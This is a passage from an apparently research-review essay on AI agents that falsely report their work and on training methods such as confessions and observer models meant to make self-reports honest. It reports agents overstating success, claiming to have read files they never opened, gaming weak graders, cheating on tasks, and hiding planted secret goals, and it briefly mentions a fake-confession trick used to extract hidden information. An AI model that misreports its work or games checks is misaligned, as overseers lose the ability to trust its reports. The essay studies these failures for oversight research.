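F1 = 2 × share caught × share of alarms correct ÷ (share caught + share of alarms correct)

FaithDetector's F1 score for unfaithful claims is 88.9%. Its macro-F1, which averages this score with the F1 score for faithful claims, is higher because most claims are faithful and easier to classify. FaithDetector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight.

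Some of FaithDetector's false alarms are disagreements about how much evidence a claim needs. One agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The file had not existed before, the command succeeded, and that command normally creates the file. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never looked at the file. FaithDetector's scores measure its agreement with the researchers' labels, which may share some of its mistakes.

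An automatic auditor also has to examine the record, not just the report. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the final state of simulated apps. Language models acting as judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had completed the task, even though an agent that falsely reports success writes the same kind of message.

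### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that searching an agent's files for the numbers in its research paper misses the most common error. It examines papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open scientific problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers had passed the benchmark's integrity check, which a language model carries out.

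The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or other numbers that did not report a result. Among the remaining 211:

- 158 came from the result that the paper described.
- 47 appeared in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.
- 6 did not appear in the available files as a result.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 had a real but wrong source. The share is 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. One paper gave a standard deviation where it should have given an average error. Another reported that a method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

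These errors could lead a reader to adopt a method because of a result that belongs to its competitor. But they need a different remedy from invented data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. Even the six numbers without a source may not be invented, because an agent can compute a value without saving it.

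Their automatic checker looks for the source of a number in three steps:

1. It searches the result files for values that round to the number in the paper.
2. It scores how well the words around each value match the words around the number in the paper.
3. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The real number has to score higher than all of them.

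The score in the second step is:

score = words in common ÷ √(words in either text × words around the number in the paper)

For example, one paper gave a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits, and a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, above the minimum of 0.12, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

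Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were correct. A simple search for each value would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The checker is also very cautious. On papers the researchers had set aside for testing, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify could be traced to the right result, so treating uncertified numbers as false would have been wrong more often than right.

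By contrast, when Claude Opus 5.5 was given the three best matches for each number, it recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Of the 52 numbers in the test data that both methods accepted, 51 were correct.

The overall integrity verdicts depend heavily on which model judges. When the researchers had a second model grade 30 of the papers, 12 passed, compared with six under the official judge. The two judges ran with different surrounding software, which could explain part of the difference. A percentage of papers that "fail on integrity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

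### What the developers report

AI companies also measure false reports and publish some results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overstating success among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic.

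The developers made these measurements themselves. They chose the definitions and the sessions, and outsiders can't inspect either, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. However, the companies have little reason to exaggerate the problem, and they see far more everyday use than academic researchers. Their statements are good evidence that agents make false reports outside designed tests, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

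### Lost information, poor checking or training

An agent may give a false report because it no longer has the relevant information, because it never checked, or because its training rewarded reports that make a good impression. The remedies differ, so it matters which of these is the main cause.

Lost information is a plausible explanation on long tasks, where condensing the history can remove details. It would explain many of the misattributed numbers, since an agent that remembers a value but not its source could attach it to the wrong experiment. But if forgetting were the main cause, longer runs should produce worse papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did find lower integrity scores for longer runs, but the relationship disappeared once they accounted for which agent had done the work and which problem it had worked on. Lost information also doesn't explain the file reviews well, because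 an agent that has opened only one of 240 proofs has read very little that it could forget.

The clearest evidence of poor checking comes from tasks where the agent could have looked at the result and didn't. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers interfered with websites while agents were using them. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged message that it had succeeded, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Comparing its claim with the record of its actions would have supported the claim, because the record included the false message, and only the order itself could show the error. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that agents controlling robots also frequently declared success when they could have seen that they had failed.

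Poor checking can be subtler when the agent does read the evidence. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a defective step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof, and said it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and filled in the step that normally appears there.

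Poor checking explains false claims about results better than false claims about actions. An agent can wrongly believe that its code works, but it can tell from its own record whether it opened a file. Poor checking therefore can't easily explain an agent's claim to have read 239 proofs it never opened. It could still explain a large part of what users complain about, because in the sample of admitted errors, 235 of the 339 claims overstated success and only 13 misreported an action.

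Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) offers an explanation for both kinds of claim. As Smyth and colleagues summarise it, he argues that agents oversell incomplete work because they pursue apparent success instead of actual success or honesty. Training could produce this tendency without anyone intending it. If a grader sees only the final report, falsely claiming a complete review can score higher than admitting to a partial one. When the work is long and tedious, the false claim also saves the agent many steps.

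Some direct evidence supports this. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Advani found that judges trust confident endings, which shows how a grader could make that mistake. But neither result shows that training caused the overclaims about file reviews, and Smyth and colleagues did not test whether it did.

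If agents overclaim because real work takes effort, as this account holds, false reports should be most common on hard tasks. The evidence for this is mixed. METR found that agents cheated most on its hardest tasks, according to Smyth and colleagues. But Advani found that false claims of success were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared themselves finished after very little exploration. That looks more like carelessness than an attempt to avoid effort, although training could also have taught the agents to stop early.

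The direction of the errors is also evidence about their cause. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another test of robot control, asked three agents whether each attempt had succeeded. Its figures imply that they reported success after 27 of 99 failed attempts, but reported failure after at most two of 126 successful ones. Forgetting alone should produce errors in both directions. Rewarding agents for making a good impression would produce this imbalance, but so would poor checking, if an agent assumes that its plan worked unless it sees evidence that it didn't.

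Researchers could better distinguish between the explanations by questioning the agent after it has reported. If an agent claims to have read all 240 proofs, they could ask it to list the files it opened, with its history still available. A correct list would mean that the agent had the information but did not use it in its report, which would rule out forgetting. They could then ask another copy to make the same list before writing its report. If the false claim disappeared, the agent had probably failed to check its own record. If the copy still made the false claim after listing the files correctly, training would be the more likely cause.

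## Training models to report on themselves more accurately

If training has taught agents to overclaim, different training might teach them to report accurately. Researchers have tried rewarding a model's self-report separately from its answer, giving it honest reports to imitate, and checking its reports against measurements.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model:

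1. The model answers a request, and a grader rewards the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a "confession".
3. The model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
4. A separate judging model scores this report for completeness and accuracy. The score never changes the reward for the answer.

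In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It failed, but it printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, it marked the instruction as not met.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the incentive with a coding problem that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking. Training on the answer alone favours the fake. Suppose the fake has worked and earned 1 point, and that the judge accepts half of all false denials and 90% of true admissions.

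| Report after a successful fake | Reward for the answer | Expected reward for the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Admission | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Admission, if it cancelled the answer's reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The model keeps its point even if it admits the fake. The training can work with a judge that is fairly easy to fool, as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. Barak and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases, since a model that cheated can show how it did so, and checking one stated fault is easier than searching for every possible fault. But letting the model keep its point also gives it no reason to stop cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

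### Missed and false confessions

Two rates describe how well a confession works:

missed-confession rate = violations the model does not admit ÷ all violations

false-confession rate = compliant answers the model reports as violations ÷ all compliant answers

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average probability of 4.4% that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so it is lower than the share of violations that the model failed to confess. In 1,000 cases, it would mean 44 unconfessed violations. That would be 8.8% of all violations if the model broke instructions in 500 of those cases, and 22% if it did so in 200.

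The results depend on the type of test:

| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Word counts, with a judge that counts badly | By the end of training, the model admitted nearly all its violations |
| Most other tests of misbehaviour | The model admitted more of its violations after training than before |
| Deliberately failing a test to avoid a penalty for scoring too high | The model seemed to confess less fully after training |
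| Influence of a hint or bias | In many cases, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought |

The word-count result is the most encouraging, because the same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the judge in its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate. However, many faults in long agent work are harder to confirm than a wrong word count, which is easy to check once someone points it out. In the test with deliberate failures, the model often reported its wrong answers in its confessions but left out the reason for them.

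Barak and colleagues found that training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training mainly led it to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. The report is more useful as a result, but the improvement could come from more thorough checking rather than greater honesty, since a model that says it is unsure may not be lying.

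OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. A confession might catch the false claim from the agent that said it had read 240 proofs after opening one, because the agent could find the error in its own record. But an agent that believes a wrong explanation of its results would honestly report that the explanation was correct. Barak and colleagues add that a fixed list of questions may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

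OpenAI called the method a proof of concept, and it is unclear whether any released model uses it. In the online discussion of the essay by Barak, Wu and colleagues, one of them still described deployment as a future possibility. Models would first have to learn to ignore fake confession requests. A commenter had used a similar trick to make more than 20 models reveal information they were supposed to hide.

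### Learning to admit simple errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, a user asks a school-level question, the assistant answers, and the user asks whether the answer was true. Half of the first answers are false, but the assistant always answers the second question honestly.

The researchers then gave the model four much longer tasks, each with a secret goal and an instruction to hide it. In one, the model had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive. In another, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model about its goals.

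Before training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret goal, so its F1 score was 0. After training, the score was 0.98, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original model. The results held up on three of the four tasks when the researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story to tell.

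Long agent tasks are very different from trivia, but the model didn't need much self-knowledge to generalise from one to the other. The secret goal was written in its prompt, so it only had to stop hiding it. It confessed to having received the goal whether or not it had achieved it. Training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's (61% of the time, down from 72%). Some confessions may therefore reflect weaker obedience to the order to stay silent.

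A further experiment used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Much of the improvement on secret goals remained when the training examples called the model's wrong answers true, as the model believed, but most of it disappeared when the examples correctly called those answers false. The method therefore seems to teach a model to say what it believes, which does not make its beliefs more accurate.

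In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the original training also made the model much less accurate on factual questions. The trained model gave wrong answers to 43% of a set of questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1 itself. Li and colleagues had found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks, but the training examples taught the model to give false answers.

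Chaurasia and colleagues tried to fix this by training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes naturally. They compared this with training on wrong answers that it would never give:

| | Original GPT-4.1 | Trained on its own mistakes | Trained on wrong answers it never gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on factual questions it normally gets right | 9% | 11% | 48% |
| Admissions of wrong answers minus false admissions, under orders to conceal mistakes | 5 points | 5 points | 48 points |

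Training on natural mistakes preserved the model's factual accuracy, but the honesty did not transfer. The researchers found no convincing explanation for this. They tested only one model, mostly with one training run per version.

In another test, the researchers showed the two trained versions wrong answers that the model would never give, and both rejected 89% of them. When the wrong answers were the model's own, the version trained on natural mistakes rejected 47%, and the other version rejected 27%. Training to admit errors is therefore much less useful for the errors a model makes sincerely.

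Developers can avoid damaging the working model by keeping the honest reporter separate. Li and colleagues had their trained model answer questions about work done by the original GPT-4.1. The trained model still did much better than the original, but it no longer resisted cover stories. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter that is inactive while the model does its normal work.

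### Learning to explain computations

A model can only admit what it already believes about itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to teach models new facts about themselves. They measured something about a model's internal activity or behaviour, then trained a copy of the model to state the result in words. They did this separately for three kinds of question, and also trained other models to explain the original model.

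| What the explainer has to state | Trained copy of the same model | Trained different model | No explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of text activates an internal feature | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| How the output changes if part of the internal activity is replaced | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| How the answer changes if a hint is removed | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The first row gives a judge's rating out of 100 for similarity to a reference description of the feature. The other rows give the percentage of explanations that exactly matched the measured result. The target was Llama 3.1 8B in the first row and Qwen3-8B in the others.

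Li and colleagues interpret a model's advantage in explaining itself as privileged access. But two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B explained its features as well as its own copy did, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. This fits Song and colleagues' objection that a model may do well on itself only because it resembles itself. Li and colleagues also found that explainer models did better when their internal activity was more similar to the target model's.

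The first explainer was trained on features, but it also worked to some extent on a model's full internal activity. Its descriptions of this activity scored 49.7 (a correlation multiplied by 100) at predicting activity on new text, compared with 38.9 for reusing the description of the most similar training feature. This shows transfer to new material, but not that learning to answer one kind of question helps with another.

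The last row addresses the weakness that hint tests exposed. Without training, Qwen predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when it actually changed in about half. But the question specified which hint the explainer should consider, whereas a user who asks why a model chose an answer needs it to find the important influence among many possible ones.

### An observer that shares the model's weights

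*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a method that covers a wider range of questions. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to play a second role, the "observer", which answers questions about the model in its usual role as an assistant.

In some training examples, a hidden instruction told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate. The observer saw the reply but not the instruction, and had to explain the behaviour. In others, the observer had to estimate the probability that the assistant would behave in a certain way if the request changed. The researchers then ran the changed request several times and rewarded the observer according to its Brier score.

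The tests covered five kinds of behaviour the observer had not been trained on, including lying under pressure, flattering users and cheating on coding tasks. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Who judges the assistant's behaviour | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after similar training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| The assistant, after general honesty training | 0.864 |
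| A more capable outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| The original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models, trained on the observer's examples | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer's lead over honesty training is small, and it shrinks when the honesty-trained model also gets a prompt to be honest (0.884). The test for cheating on code used only 40 conversations.

The researchers treat the last row as evidence of privileged access, because the larger models were trained on the same examples but lacked access to the assistant's internal activity. But those models also did worse than an outside model with no such training, so the training may have suited them badly. The gap of more than 0.2 therefore probably overstates the value of privileged access.

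### The objection that models learn to satisfy the grader

A model could learn to predict what its grader will conclude instead of reporting what it did. An honest report and a correct prediction of the grader's verdict agree whenever the grader is right, so training on those cases rewards both equally. When the grader misses a fault, the prediction may even get a higher reward than the honest report.

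A commenter on the essay by Barak and colleagues gave an example with numbers. Suppose a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing subtle tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the report as inaccurate. If an accepted report earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, silence earns 0.999 on average and honesty earns 0.95. One of the essay's authors replied that they were giving the judge more computing power and adding heavy penalties for omissions. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be very heavy. If the model loses L points when the judge catches an omission, honesty pays only when

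0.999 − 0.001L < 0.95, or L > 49

Large rewards for admissions can cause a different problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied small models that had to judge whether a program was correct. A model earned b points for answering "correct", which the grader did not check, and r points for answering "buggy" if it also gave an input on which the program failed. If a share p of the inputs it gives for buggy programs do make them fail, admitting the bug earns more on average than answering "correct" roughly when p × r > b. One model started with p = 0.735, so with b at 1 point, r had to be above about 1.36.

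When the reward was well below this threshold, models learned to label nearly everything correct. In a version with logic puzzles, a probe could still recover the right verdict from the internal activity of a model that had stopped giving it. When p × r was three times b, two coding models labelled about half of the correct programs buggy. These models were judging programs, not reporting on themselves, but a developer who rewards confessions too heavily might get false ones in the same way.

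Models already make some false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits they had not been trained to have, including inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, and two Qwen models in 0% to 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no planted habit gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details came largely from the question's wording.

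### Grading reports against known facts

Researchers can answer part of the objection by grading reports against facts instead of a judge's impression. They can check an agent's account of which files it opened against a record of its actions, and calibration training compares a model's stated confidence with its results. Another commenter on the confessions essay suggested planting subtle opportunities to cheat. Researchers would then know what to look for and could reward honest reports of faults that an ordinary judge would miss.

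But researchers can plant only some kinds of fault, so the reply works only if honesty transfers to the rest. A capable model might also recognise the planted cases and be honest only there. A test of transfer should therefore use a new kind of task. If a model has trained on coding tasks with planted cheats, for example, researchers could give it laboratory data to analyse and plant faults of a different kind. These invented results show three possible outcomes:

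| Admits faults that a grader would notice | Admits faults that only the researchers know about | Confesses when there is no fault | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 3% | Honest reporting has transferred |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | The model predicts what the grader will notice |
| 90% | 85% | 80% | The model confesses to almost anything |

The second column matters most because it is where the honest report and the grader's verdict differ. The model would have to be able to notice the faults, or a low score could just reflect ignorance. Some tests should also use unplanted faults that experts found later, in case the model recognises planted ones. To show that the model's report draws on self-knowledge, it would also have to score higher than a report by an outside model that reads the same record.

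*Spilling the Beans* comes close to the first row. It used a new kind of task and a known fact, and found very few false confessions, but the researchers had planted the secret in the prompt in every case. The observer was accurate on behaviours it had not trained on and outperformed an outside model, but its tests did not cover reports on hours of agent work. The evidence so far supports some transfer of honesty, but does not show that it extends to hard-to-verify faults on long tasks.

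### What this training does for general lessons

Most of these methods improve reports about what a model did or would do, not lessons about the task. A confession covers one answer. If the model lists "I tested this on only one website" among its uncertainties, the confession could make a lesson more cautious, but the judge doesn't test the lesson on other websites. Training on admissions brings a model's statements closer to its beliefs, so a model that believes a false lesson will still state it.

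The explainers and the observer learn to make claims that apply to new cases. Researchers can check a claim such as "This feature responds to city names" on new text, and the observer predicts what the model would do if a request were changed. But these claims are about the model rather than the task. For example, a model could correctly predict that it will square the next number and still be wrong that squaring is the rule.

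To train better lessons directly, developers could have the model state its lesson and then reward it for how well the lesson predicts new cases:

lesson reward = new cases the lesson predicts correctly ÷ all new cases

Suppose a model has seen only the inputs 0 and 2, for which doubling and squaring give the same results. If the true rule is doubling, a model that states "double" would earn full marks on 3, 4 and 5, while one that states "square" would earn none. For explanations of research results, Eulig's regime-shift check could supply the new cases. Rewarding notes or summaries for improving later work would be simpler, but could also reward false notes that happen to help.

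None of the training methods above uses such a reward for lessons about a task. That reward would have its own version of the grader problem, because a model that is always given the same kinds of new case could learn lessons that hold only for those kinds. Developers would need to keep whole types of task out of training and check whether the model's lessons are also more accurate on those types.
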